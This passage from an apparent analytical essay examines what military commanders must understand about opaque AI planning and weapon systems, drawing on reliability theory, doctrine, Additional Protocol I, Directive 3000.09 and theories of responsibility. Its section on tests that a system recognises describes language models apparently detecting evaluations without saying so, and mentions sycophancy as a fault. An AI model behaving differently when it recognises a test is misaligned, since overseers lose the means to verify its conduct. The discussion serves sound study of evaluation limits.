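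Systems that only find patterns in data are an exception. Durán imagines a version of BenevolentAI with no biology built into it, and says researchers could still come to trust its choice of drug after clinical trials. Even the real system needed outside scrutiny. After it picked baricitinib, other doctors warned that the drug could harm patients with weak immune systems, and the system's developers accepted limits on when to rely on it.

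A system can also be reliable in one place and not in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, though Durán notes that reporters found many of IBM's claims exaggerated. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Durán admits that computational reliabilism does not yet include a method for weighing conflicting types of evidence.

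### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for about half a century and are still uncertain how it works. Defenders of opaque AI in medicine argue that if we accept such drugs because they have passed careful tests, we should accept an accurate diagnostic program on the same terms. Aristotle similarly said that people with long experience and no theory often get better results than people who have only the theory.

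Explanations have also misled doctors. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the plausible theory that this would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed the theory was false. Many people expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were developing more cancer, and dying more often, than those who did not.

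The defenders would approve a program only for the task on which researchers had tested it, compare it with the best alternative in trials on real patients, and keep checking it after doctors began to use it. One of their examples, which Durán also discusses, is a neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was accurate under the usual care, because hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But if a doctor had used the network to decide whom to send home, asthma patients could have died because they didn't get that care.

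The argument from medicine is strong, but a drug trial is more than a record of predictions. In a randomised trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, which is an intervention in Woodward's sense. They learn what happens if a doctor prescribes lithium, though not why. A forecaster who has only observed patients doesn't know this. So the example supports relying on an opaque system after the right kind of experiment, but gives much less support to relying on one because it has predicted well so far.

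Lithium also stays the same from year to year, and patients don't try to defeat it, whereas engineers update military software and enemies try to fool it. Some critics add that even in medicine, patients may do better with a slightly less accurate program if their doctor can see how it works and so uses it more sensibly.

### The handler and the dog

Many weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves contain little or no AI. Some missiles home in on enemy radar signals, and the guns that defend ships against missiles judge a threat mainly by its speed and heading. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) argues that if combatants can predict when such a weapon will work and when it won't, and act on that knowledge, this may be enough for them to use it responsibly. Knowing why it works or fails might help them learn to predict it faster, but they don't need to be engineers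 to recognise a situation in which the weapon is likely to cause an accident.

Wood uses the combat assault dog as a model for more complex and opaque systems. The army trains the dog for a long time and pairs it with a handler who knows it very well. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but the handler can predict what it will do, including when it will misbehave. An animal psychologist may know far more about what drives dogs in general but be worse at predicting what this one will do.

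Wood also has a dog, Buddy, and can distinguish at least six ways he sniffs. When Buddy knows there is food nearby and is trying to reach it first, Wood has to put him on the leash at once, because some human food is poisonous to dogs. A stranger would just see a dog sniffing. Telling the stranger that Buddy sniffs faster and more frantically when he has found food wouldn't help much, because the stranger doesn't know how fast Buddy normally sniffs.

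Wood concludes that explanations are mainly useful to the people who design an AI system or investigate its failures. If a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody is there to read its explanations during the mission. If someone supervises it, a short explanation will probably leave out subtle factors that matter, and a full one will take too long to read in a fight. Explanations can also be worthless. Wood cites an image classifier that produced nearly the same heat map to explain why a picture might show a Siberian husky and why it might show a flute.

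Wood also worries that armies will treat explainability as a formality and let poorly trained people operate a system because it comes with explanations. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Wood doesn't think a better explanation of the ship's combat system would have prevented this, and blames overconfidence in the system, a poor interface and bad cooperation between units.

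Wood is persuasive about who can use explanations in the middle of a fight. But Buddy is a strange example of prediction without understanding, because Wood knows why Buddy is sniffing and says that the reason determines what the owner has to do about it. Wood also says that familiarity produces "a sort of understanding" that explanations can't capture. Grimm's account of grasping doesn't require words, so on that account a good handler probably understands the dog. If so, Wood has shown only that a soldier can manage without a verbal explanation, not that a soldier can manage without understanding.

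An update can change a program's behaviour overnight while the screen looks the same, whereas a dog's character rarely changes that quickly. However, engineers can run thousands of identical copies of a program and pool the results, which no dog trainer can do.

### What the system will meet

Arthur Holland Michel's report *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020), written for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats predictability and understandability as separate properties of a military system. UNIDIR's *Mystery Machines* (2020), which announced the report, says there was still "significant ambiguity" about what either word meant. A system can have either property without the other. The aide at the river crossing can predict what the software will do without understanding it, and a programmer who understands a random tie-break still can't predict its result.

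Holland Michel also argues that every autonomous system is unpredictable to some degree, however well it works. Suppose an army sends a drone to map a network of tunnels. The drone may be very reliable, but the people who launch it don't know what it will find, so they can't know exactly what it will do.

Wood replies that we also can't say what soldiers sent into the tunnels will do until we know what they will meet there. The same is true even of a simple program that always gives the same output for the same input. We need to predict what the drone will do *given* what it meets, for example that it will turn back if it reaches water.

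This is a good reply, but it sets a high standard. Meeting it requires correct answers to what-if questions about the drone's inputs, and a long record in dry tunnels doesn't show what the drone would do in flooded ones. Similarly, Officer A could predict the route planner very well until the fuel depots moved.

A single reliability score is also of little use for this kind of prediction, because it combines familiar and changed cases, as the route-planner officers' scores did. An operator can't tell from an overall score that the drone maps dry tunnels well and flooded ones badly. An operator who knows this can keep the drone out of the water, or send it in and expect a poor map. A handler likewise knows the conditions in which the dog goes wrong.

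Nobody can list all these conditions in advance. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns* that autonomous systems may not perform in real use as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Wood accepts that even a well-trained system will sometimes surprise its handler. A good handler may at least notice that a situation is unfamiliar and hold the dog back, but noticing is harder with software whose inputs the operator never sees.

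### Right answers for wrong reasons

In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, asks whether it is enough that a system "happens to have produced acceptable answers in tests". The system may have reached those answers for the wrong reasons, and the same reasoning could later produce a disastrous mistake.

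The image classifier that told wolves from huskies by the background is a harmless example. For a military one, suppose a program finds artillery in aerial photographs, and its developers took all the test photographs in the wet season. The program may be responding to the guns, or to the muddy tracks around them. Bayes' rule gives the effect of the test results on the odds between these two possibilities:

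new odds = old odds × P(results | guns) / P(results | tracks)

If a program that looks for tracks would do just as well on wet-season photographs as one that looks for guns, the fraction equals 1. Testing the system on another 10,000 of those photographs then won't change the odds.

Now suppose the developers add ten photographs from the dry season, when there are no tracks. A program that looks for guns gets 98 percent of such photographs right, while a program that looks for tracks has to guess and gets half of them right. If the program gets all ten right, the odds that it looks for guns rather than tracks rise by a factor of (0.98/0.5)¹⁰, or about 840, which is more than any number of familiar photographs could raise them.

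So test results can answer Boothby's question if the tests include cases in which the right and wrong reasons lead to different answers. But somebody has to think of the mud first. An explanation can help here, because a heat map that highlighted the tracks would give the testers an idea of what to photograph next. That fits Wood's view that explanations are for the people who build and test a system. The soldier can then rely on the record partly because somebody else understood enough to design the tests.

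Boothby wants testers to have a complete list of the things that can make a system go wrong, and to test for all of them. If Holland Michel is right that some failures are impossible to anticipate, no such list exists. People also make mistakes, but Boothby argues that we can usually identify and understand a person's mistake and learn from it, which may be impossible with an AI system. This is partly true, but people often make up their reasons afterwards too.

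The remaining risk matters more for some tasks than for others. Boothby expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to demand more of it where mistakes are worse. A decision to use nuclear weapons might require a trustworthiness score of ten out of ten.

A record of past runs can't show that a system will never fail. Suppose a system has run *n* times without failing, and that the runs were independent and typical of its later use. If its failure rate were *p*, the chance of this record would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls below 5 percent once *p* is more than about 3/*n*, so after 1,000 clean runs we can be fairly confident that the system fails less than 0.3 percent of the time. To be equally confident that it fails less than once in a million runs, we would need about three million clean runs. We could collect that many for a program that reads photographs, but not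 for one that advises on whether to start a war.

### Tests that the system recognises

Those calculations assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as it does in use, which can be wrong. A dog that never touches the sandwiches while someone is in the kitchen may eat them when it is alone. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect emissions tests and reduce pollution only during the tests.

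Some language models, such as Claude Opus 4.6, also seem to recognise certain tests without saying so. Recognising a test may not make a model behave any better, but if it behaves well in tests it has recognised, testers can't tell from those tests whether it would behave equally well elsewhere.

A record of good behaviour can be much weaker evidence if the model recognises when it is being tested. Suppose it behaves well in 1,000 tests but recognises 900 of them. In the worst case, only the other 100 are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. We could then be confident only that it misbehaves in less than 3 percent of such cases, rather than less than 0.3 percent. If it recognised all 1,000, the record would put no limit on how often it misbehaves in such cases, and running more tests of the same kind would not help.

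Military exercises may be easy to tell apart from war. The place names may be invented, the enemy may always attack on the second morning, and there may be no refugees on the roads. A planning system that had learned these signs might do well in 200 exercises without providing any real evidence of how it would perform in war. It could have learned one set of habits for exercises and another for everything else, without deceiving anyone.

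Boothby says that tests should reproduce the kinds, sources and quantity of data a system will receive in use, and the tasks people will give it. This would also make the tests harder for the system to distinguish from real use. An army could go further and run the system on live data alongside its human staff for some months, without acting on the output. The system's inputs would then contain fewer signs that it was being tested, although its behaviour might still change once people began to follow its advice.

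### Plans

Even a fair test needs a correct answer to compare the output with. Pfaff (2026), in *Fighting with Data*, a monograph for the US Army War College, argues that reliability is least helpful when an AI system produces plans, predictions or judgments of what the enemy intends. An operator can check a classifier's claim that a vehicle is a tank by looking at the image, but when a system proposes a *course of action* (a candidate plan put before a commander), nobody can check beforehand whether it will work.

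The result of a battle may not show whether the plan was good. Pfaff points out that a plan that failed may have been the best one available, and a plan that succeeded may have rested on a spurious correlation. In the American Civil War, General Ulysses S. Grant broke the accepted rules in his campaign against Vicksburg. He left his supply lines behind, manoeuvred between two enemy forces and crossed the Mississippi with no protected line of retreat. General William Tecumseh Sherman, one of his subordinates, did not see the possibilities that Grant saw, but the city fell. Pfaff allows that Grant may have been gambling under political pressure, and we can't tell from the victory alone whether he was brilliant or lucky.

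One victory is weak evidence that a planning system is good. Suppose a good system's plans succeed 60 percent of the time and an ordinary staff's plans succeed 50 percent of the time. A single success is then only 1.2 times as likely if the system is good as if it is no better than the staff. We would need about 200 comparable battles to tell the two apart by the usual statistical standards. No commander fights that many, and the enemy would change its methods long before then.

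A general who chooses plan B never finds out how plan C would have gone. Doctors face the same problem with a single patient, but they can give one drug to 500 people and another drug to 500 more. An army could try both plans thousands of times in a simulation and build an excellent record of which plans win there, but it would still need some other reason to think that the real enemy behaves like the simulated one.

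Pfaff criticises computational reliabilism for treating reliability as a statistical fact about outputs, when a good record is little assurance that a system will do well in a new situation. Pfaff also objects that an output can be true but useless. The first objection is a little unfair to Durán, who denies that reliability is just a track record and also asks for expert knowledge.

Plans still fit badly into Durán's theory. Durán defines a reliable algorithm as one that produces true outputs most of the time, but a plan can't be true or false. Durán does use "true" loosely, to mean good enough for the purpose at hand. Somebody then has to judge whether a plan was good enough, and the result of the battle is poor evidence for that.

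Pfaff wants to judge a system by how well the whole arrangement of people, machines and data fits the situation in which an army is fighting. One measure Pfaff discusses, "cognitive resonance", runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely a system's recommendations match the preferences and expectations of the person deciding. A system that always recommended what the commander already wanted to do would score very well, yet Boothby lists sycophancy among the faults that testers should look for. Pfaff also warns that trusting a system because it agrees with our experience can reinforce our biases.

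### Which tasks can a record support?

Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as identifying a vehicle, has a right answer that more data usually helps us find. Working out what an enemy general is planning is a mystery, because it involves deception and changing intentions, and we may never know whether we got it right.

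Some military judgments fall in between. If an analyst says there is probably a supply depot in a particular wood and soldiers find none, Pfaff notes that the analyst was not necessarily wrong. The chance of a depot may have been 70 percent, and this was one of the 30 percent of cases without one. We can still check such estimates across many cases. If a system gives each of 100 woods a 70 percent chance of containing a depot, soldiers should find depots in about 70 of them. If they find 40, the system's probabilities are wrong.

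A record is therefore worth most for tasks that come up often and have answers that somebody can check soon afterwards.

| Task | When can somebody check the answer? | What can a good record support? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an incoming missile by its speed and heading | Within seconds, over many trials | Relying on the system where the air traffic is like that in the trials |
| Finding tanks in photographs | Usually at once | Relying on it in the seasons, terrain and camouflage that testers have tried |
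| Predicting how long a convoy will take | After every journey | Relying on its times for similar roads and vehicles |
| Estimating the chance of a depot in a wood | Later, and only in bulk | Relying on its probabilities until the enemy changes its habits |
| Judging what the enemy intends | Often never | Very little |
| Choosing the best of several plans | Never fully, because the army carries out only one | Very little |

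A plan contains many smaller claims, and a record can support some of them even if it can't support the whole plan. Pfaff reports that Scale Donovan, a military planning platform, has no means of calculating movement rates, so the rates its model gives are guesses. An army can check those rates against real marches. If a system's bridging times have been right in forty exercises on rivers like this one, the commander can reasonably plan around them. Those exercises are much weaker evidence that plan B is better than plan C, because nobody was really defending the far bank.

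## What do law, doctrine and theories of responsibility ask a commander to understand?

A commander who approves plan B has to meet standards from several sources. Armies have *doctrine*, the official guidance they teach on how to fight and command. International law limits what an attack may do to civilians, governments have policies on autonomous weapons, and philosophers have theories about when a person is to blame. Nearly all of these standards require someone to understand the situation at the river, the plan or the software, depending on the standard, but few define "understand".

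### Understanding the situation

The US Army's *Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019) describes four levels of meaning. Suppose a drone photographs vehicles across a river. The photographs are *data*. When the staff sort them by time and place, they have *information*. If they work out that a tank company has moved to the southern ridge, they have *knowledge*. The commander reaches *understanding* by applying judgment to that knowledge, perhaps seeing that the enemy expects a crossing at the ford and could not get its tanks back to the northern bridge in under an hour.

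The Army describes this top level as "knowing enough about the situation to change it by applying action." This is close to Woodward's account of explanation. If an intelligence officer can forecast enemy shelling from radio traffic but doesn't know whether jamming the radios would prevent it, the officer doesn't yet know enough to change the situation.

Commanders don't always have to put their understanding into words. The Army lets them decide intuitively, which it defines as reaching a conclusion in a way the decision maker does not expressly know. Its position is closer to that of Grimm, who thinks people can understand what they can't explain, than to Pritchard's. But it also tells commanders to avoid deciding purely by intuition, and to have the staff check an intuitive decision if there is time.

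The British Ministry of Defence's *Understanding and Decision-making* (JDP 04, 2016) separates understanding why from prediction more clearly. It defines *insight* as knowing why something has happened or is happening, and *foresight* as anticipating what may happen. Understanding involves both.

The Ministry also distinguishes understanding from knowledge. Knowledge lets people respond on cue with what they know, but they need understanding to judge when to use it. The aide, who says "plan B" whenever plan B has the shortest march, is responding on cue. Understanding also requires people to apply what they have learned in new and sometimes confusing settings, so predicting well in familiar cases would not be enough.

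The Ministry is less careful elsewhere. It defines situational awareness as a kind of understanding, but says this awareness need not include why anything happened. It also says that understanding provides insight and, a few pages later, that applying judgement to insight generates understanding, so it is unclear which comes first.

Defence in Depth's *The doctrine of understanding and the illusion of control* (2015) criticises the first edition, from 2010. It mentions "elementary epistemological challenges" about the nature of knowledge and understanding, but sets them aside to argue that commanders who want understanding will not always get it. The post also calls it fairly worrying that people need doctrine to remind them to understand things.

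### Setting the criteria before seeing the plans

The Army's companion publication *The Operations Process* (ADP 5-0, 2019) describes planning as partly the art and science of "understanding a situation". When a commander has a full staff and enough time, they use the *military decision-making process*, which has seven steps:

1. *Receipt of mission.* Orders arrive, and the commander gives the staff initial guidance, such as how long they have to plan.
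2. *Mission analysis.* The staff work out what the orders require, what they know and what they are assuming. The commander states the purpose of the operation and gives guidance for planning, and they settle the criteria for judging plans.
3. *Course of action development.* The staff draw up several plans and drop any that are not feasible, acceptable or suitable, that are incomplete, or that differ too little from the others.
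4. *Course of action analysis.* The staff war-game each plan, working through what the enemy might do at each stage and how their own side would respond.
5. *Course of action comparison.* The staff score the plans against the criteria and recommend one.
6. *Course of action approval.* The commander accepts a plan, changes it or sends the staff back to work.
7. *Orders production.* The staff turn the plan into orders and hand it to the people who will carry it out.

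The criteria are set early so that nobody can choose them to favour a plan they already like. The choice of criteria can easily decide the result. In the table below, the staff have ranked three plans from 1 (best) to 3 (worst) on each criterion, and the plan with the lowest total wins.

| | Speed | Expected casualties | Simplicity | Total if speed counts triple | Total if casualties count triple |
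|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Plan B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 11 |
| Plan C | 2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 11 |

Plan B is better if speed matters most, and plan A is better if limiting casualties does. No fact about the river settles how the commander should weigh the two. That depends on how much a delay matters to the rest of the campaign and how many lives it is worth risking to avoid one. ADP 6-0 offers the general guidance that when responsibilities conflict, the mission comes before soldiers and soldiers come before resources. Commanders must still judge how important this mission is and how much risk it justifies. That judgement requires weighing reasons, which is different from predicting what will happen or understanding why it happened.

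War-gaming helps the commander and staff understand the plan. The staff ask what-if questions, such as what the reserve will do if the bridging is late, and change the plan if they don't like the answer. An officer who has been through this knows why the reserve waits on the near bank. If software generates, filters and ranks the plans, it carries out most of steps 3 to 5, and the commander and staff can easily miss the discussions in which they would have learned the reasons behind the plan.

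ADP 6-0 says that comparing plans this way is slow and that a change in conditions may require a complete re-evaluation. A commander who set the weights will at least know which changes should matter.

### Weighing harm against advantage

Additional Protocol I (1977) is a treaty that protects civilians in wars between states. Britain is a party to it. The United States signed it but never ratified it, although it accepts that some of the same rules bind it as customary law. Article 57 gives several duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". They must:

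- do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military ones;
- take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and tactics, to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- not launch an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated";
- cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
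- choose the target that is expected to endanger civilians least, if several would give a similar advantage.

The rule against excessive harm is called *proportionality*. Suppose plan B includes shelling a mortar team beside a farmhouse. The staff expect the shelling to kill the four civilians inside, and expect the mortars to hit the bridging crews if nobody stops them. Software might make both predictions better than the staff can. But the treaty doesn't specify how many civilian deaths are acceptable to protect the crews, so somebody has to judge whether four would be excessive. The commander needs predictions about the plan and a judgement of the reasons for and against it, but Article 57 doesn't mention understanding how anyone arrived at the predictions.

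The duty to choose the least dangerous target applies only "when a choice is possible". If the software has filtered out a plan that would have hit the mortar team's ammunition truck on an empty road, the commander may not know there was a choice. The article doesn't settle whether a choice counts as possible when the person deciding never saw the alternative, though its duties also apply to the people who planned the attack.

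Lawyers usually judge these decisions by what a reasonable commander would have done. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia thought that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably weigh civilian lives differently. It proposed the "reasonable military commander" as the standard. In 2003, the judges who tried Stanislav Galić, a general in the siege of Sarajevo, asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator" could have expected if they made reasonable use of the information available.

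A commander can therefore be wrong about the facts without breaking the law. In 1944 the German general Lothar Rendulic had much of northern Norway burned because he believed, mostly wrongly, that Soviet forces were about to pursue him. An American military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on this charge in 1948, though not on others, because it judged the situation as it had appeared to him at the time. That case was about military necessity, but courts treat proportionality similarly. Philosophers who think understanding why something happens requires a true explanation would say that Rendulic did not understand his situation, but the tribunal required only that his belief be honest and reasonable.

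The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which killed three people, is closer to the case of a commander who relies on software. American intelligence officers had the right street address for their intended target, a Yugoslav arms agency, but used an unsuitable method to find it on the map. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still had the embassy at its old location. The committee that proposed the reasonable-commander standard also reviewed this attack. It concluded that the aircrew were not responsible for being given the wrong target, and that it would be inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because officials of another agency had given them wrong information.

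The same reasoning might protect a commander who relied on planning software with a good record, but presumably not one who had reason to doubt the output. "Reasonable use" of information surely includes noticing signs that the output may be wrong, such as a map that is six weeks old. Criminal liability for disproportionate attacks is narrower still, because the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires the attacker to have known that the harm would be clearly excessive.

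### Understanding the weapon

Armies have written separate rules for autonomous weapons. The main American one is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding.

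The directive requires both predictability and understanding, which Holland Michel treated as separate properties. Testing must provide enough confidence that a weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions, against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. This requires predicting how the weapon will behave when conditions change, so a long record on a quiet test range would not be enough. If engineers change the software after the first operational tests, testers must check that the safety features still work. If the algorithms, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those in the original approval, the weapon needs a new approval.

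The military services must also make sure, through training and doctrine, that operators and commanders "understand the functioning, capabilities, and limitations of a system's autonomy". To know a weapon's capabilities and limitations, a commander has to be able to answer what-if questions about its inputs, such as whether it can still tell a tank from a tractor in fog. "Functioning" could mean what the weapon does or how it works, and how it works might take a commander much longer to learn.

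The Pentagon also requires the technology and data sources to be "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel", but it doesn't say which personnel are relevant. It may be enough if the engineers can explain the weapon and the commander knows when it fails, which is roughly the arrangement Wood recommends.

These requirements come from the January 2023 text. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). DefenseScoop also reports that the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons. Outsiders therefore can't tell from past approvals how much understanding the reviewers expected.

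The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, notes that there is no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons. States have been discussing these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2025, the chair of the expert group circulated a working text that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", a phrase that leaves open what the human has to know.

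On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the convention agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument. AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) reports that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Most states entered the talks wanting a legally binding agreement, but the United States and Russia were reluctant. The conference president, Julien Thoni, expects the next stage to establish which weapons states can forbid under international humanitarian law and which they can only regulate.

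In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a more specific test, under which states would ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. Listing all three at least suggests that predicting a weapon's effects is not the same as understanding them. Because the test applies to effects, it could rule out a weapon with a simple, familiar program if its users had no idea what the weapon would encounter.

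### Rules that leave out planning software

Most of these weapons rules would not apply to the software at the river crossing. Directive 3000.09 excludes unarmed platforms and systems "that are not weapon systems". It covers weapons that point out possible targets to an operator or rank selected targets by priority. So the directive applies to software on a missile launcher that ranks three tanks, but probably not to software in a headquarters that ranks three plans, each of which involves destroying a hundred tanks. The UN talks are also about weapons.

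This seems an odd place to draw the line if the purpose is to preserve human judgment over the use of force, since the choice of plan may affect far more lives. The usual justification is that a commander decides whether to carry out a plan, whereas an autonomous weapon can fire at a target without anyone deciding to. The strength of this justification depends on how much the commander actually decides.

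*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses treating the software behind a *kill chain*, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system itself. That would require a new definition of lethal autonomous weapons and changes to regulation, doctrine and training. Even the new definition might not cover a program that recommends where to cross a river.

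Some other standards already apply to planning software. Additional Protocol I regulates what people decide, so it applies whenever a plan includes an attack, whatever tools the planners used. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles for AI also cover systems that aren't weapons. One of them is that relevant personnel should have "an appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", which means understanding the system itself.

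The closest match is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. The United States launched it in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. It covers people who "use or approve the use of" military AI, which the American government explained includes software that helps leaders make decisions. Under the declaration, states should train these people to "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems", both to help them make judgments that suit the context and to reduce *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

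These purposes help show how much understanding is enough. The aide predicts the ranking very well but would still be prone to automation bias, because predicting that plan B will come first doesn't help the aide notice when it shouldn't. A commander who knew that the software ignores cloud cover could notice on the first cloudy day that plan B shouldn't come first.

### Who has to know enough to be responsible?

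Under ADP 6-0, the commander alone is responsible for everything the command does or fails to do. The Army assigns this responsibility by rank. Philosophers usually think that whether a person deserves blame also depends on what they knew.

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for people to be in control of such a system. The *tracking condition* is that the system responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The *tracing condition* is that what the system does can be traced back to at least one of its designers or users. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do, how it may affect the world, and that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects.

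Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on work by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who used tracing to explain why we blame drunk drivers. A driver may be too drunk to control the car when it crashes, but we can trace the crash back to when the driver was sober and chose to drink. Similarly, a commander who can't stop a missile in flight may be responsible for approving its launch.

Suppose plan B sends a column of tanks through a village because the software ignores settlements with fewer than 50 people. The programmer knows about this limit but has never imagined being blamed for deaths in a particular valley. The commander expects to be blamed but doesn't know about the limit. The tracing condition isn't met, because it requires the same person to understand both how the software behaves and their own responsibility for the results.

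The words "in a position to understand" make the condition easier to meet, because it may be enough that the commander could have asked the programmer about villages. But the condition then depends on whether the programmer could be reached and how long the commander had to decide. The condition also doesn't require that the person be the commander, so an army could satisfy it with a well-informed engineer and still have a commander who approves whatever the system lists first.

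Theories of moral responsibility usually include a more general *knowledge condition*, which goes back to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he says that people do not act voluntarily if they are ignorant of the particular facts of what they are doing. One of his examples is a man who set off a catapult when he only wanted to show how it worked. The man may have understood the mechanism very well, but he didn't know that he was about to fire it.

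Philosophers distinguish several things a person might have to be aware of to be responsible for an action, including what they are doing, its consequences, why it matters morally and what they could do instead. None of these is knowledge of how software works. A commander can know that a plan will put a village under fire, and that this is a reason against it, without knowing how the software produced the plan. It is harder for the commander to know the alternatives when the software has already discarded several dozen plans.

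People are often blameworthy despite their ignorance. Holly Smith, in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), describes a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor didn't know this could happen, but would have known if he had kept up with the medical journals. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen think we can blame such a person only if they are to blame for an earlier failure to find out. That is rare, because the earlier failure often has an innocent explanation too. George Sher disagrees, and thinks people can be responsible for things they never noticed if a reasonable person in their position would have noticed.

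The disagreement matters when a commander approves a plan without asking how old its map is. If the commander thought of the question but ignored it to save time, both sides would allow blame. If the question never occurred to them, Sher could still blame them, but Zimmerman and Rosen would look for an earlier fault, such as skipping training on how the maps go out of date. Sher's view is closer to the law's reasonable-commander standard. The practical lesson for armies is similar on either view, because a commander trained to ask about the map has less excuse for not asking.

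### Where nobody defines "understand"

Under most of the standards, the person deciding should have some idea of what will happen as a result. The British call this foresight, Additional Protocol I refers to expected harm, and the tracing condition requires some grasp of possible effects. The standards differ on whether the person must also know why those effects would occur.

| Standard | What must somebody understand or judge? | What does this take? | Is "understand" defined? |
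|---|---|---|---|
| ADP 6-0 | The situation and the consequences of a decision | Knowing how to change the situation, and judgment | Yes |
| JDP 04 | The situation | Understanding-why and prediction | Yes, though not consistently |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | The effects of a planned attack | Prediction, then a judgement of reasons | The article does not use the word |
| Directive 3000.09 | The weapon system | Prediction in changed cases, and perhaps how the weapon works | No |
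| 2023 declaration | Any military AI system | Knowing what it can and cannot do | No |
| Tracing condition | The system, its effects and one's own responsibility | Prediction, and awareness of possible blame | Not in any detail |
| Knowledge condition | One's own action | Awareness of what it is, what it will cause and why that matters | Philosophers disagree about how much awareness is needed |

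The two armies that define understanding define it for situations, and the governments that require people to understand AI systems don't define the term. This leaves much of its meaning to whoever writes the training. Directive 3000.09, whose glossary has no entry for "understand", requires the services to certify that operators have been trained in a system's capabilities. If the same rule applied to planning software, the aide could pass a test on 20 familiar rankings, Officer B could pass one on what happens when the depots move, and the programmer could pass one on the code. Each test would measure something that a reasonable person might call understanding how the system functions.

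## Which kind of understanding does approving a machine-framed option require?

Officer A and Officer B now have a newer version of the route planner. It compares all the roads leading to the front, rules out any on which the convoy would burn more than 6,000 litres of fuel, and ranks the rest from least fuel to most. Tonight's convoy is carrying ammunition. Enemy drones attack convoys on all of these roads, so a passing convoy endangers the people who live along its route.

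| Route | Fuel (litres) | People living beside the road | Place on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 4,800 | 900 | First |
| South | 5,200 | 1,400 | Second |
| Valley | 5,700 | 1,100 | Third |
| Ridge | 6,200 | 40 | Not shown |

Both officers correctly predict what the screen will show. Officer A has noticed that the order is nearly always north, south, valley when the bridge is open, and Officer B works out the fuel. The commander approves the north route, which puts 900 people at risk. The ridge route would have put 40 at risk, but it exceeded the fuel ceiling by 200 litres. A supply officer set that ceiling in the spring, when the depots were nearly empty, but they are now full.

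A careful commander could have made the same mistake. Of the three routes on the screen, the north route passes the fewest people and uses the least fuel, so counting the houses beside each road would only have made the commander more confident.

These three routes are machine-framed options, meaning that software generated, filtered and ranked them before anyone saw them. The example is invented, but *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes military decision-support systems that generate, evaluate and rank courses of action, and warns that framing effects may undermine a commander's judgement. Rosen and Anderson-Samways write in *AI Decision Support Systems* that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it".

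Militaries are adopting decision-support software quickly. NATO announced in August 2026 that its version of Maven, a battlefield management system that uses AI, was fully operational (*Strategy and AI, Part I*, Military Strategy Magazine, 2026). In October the US Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands (Terrill, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, 2026). During the war with Iran, technology experts built dozens of prototype apps alongside the staff of US Transportation Command, which moves American troops and supplies (Vincent, *Tech expert 'embeds' prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, 2026).

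A commander's approval protects people only if the commander would have refused a bad plan. To find out which kinds of understanding that requires, we can test five. For each one, we imagine a commander who lacks it but has the other four, and ask whether that commander might still approve a bad plan.

### Predicting the ranking

The commander sees the ranking before deciding. Someone who predicted it knows no more about the roads than someone who has just read it, so a commander who could never have predicted the ranking can still approve or refuse the north route for good reasons.

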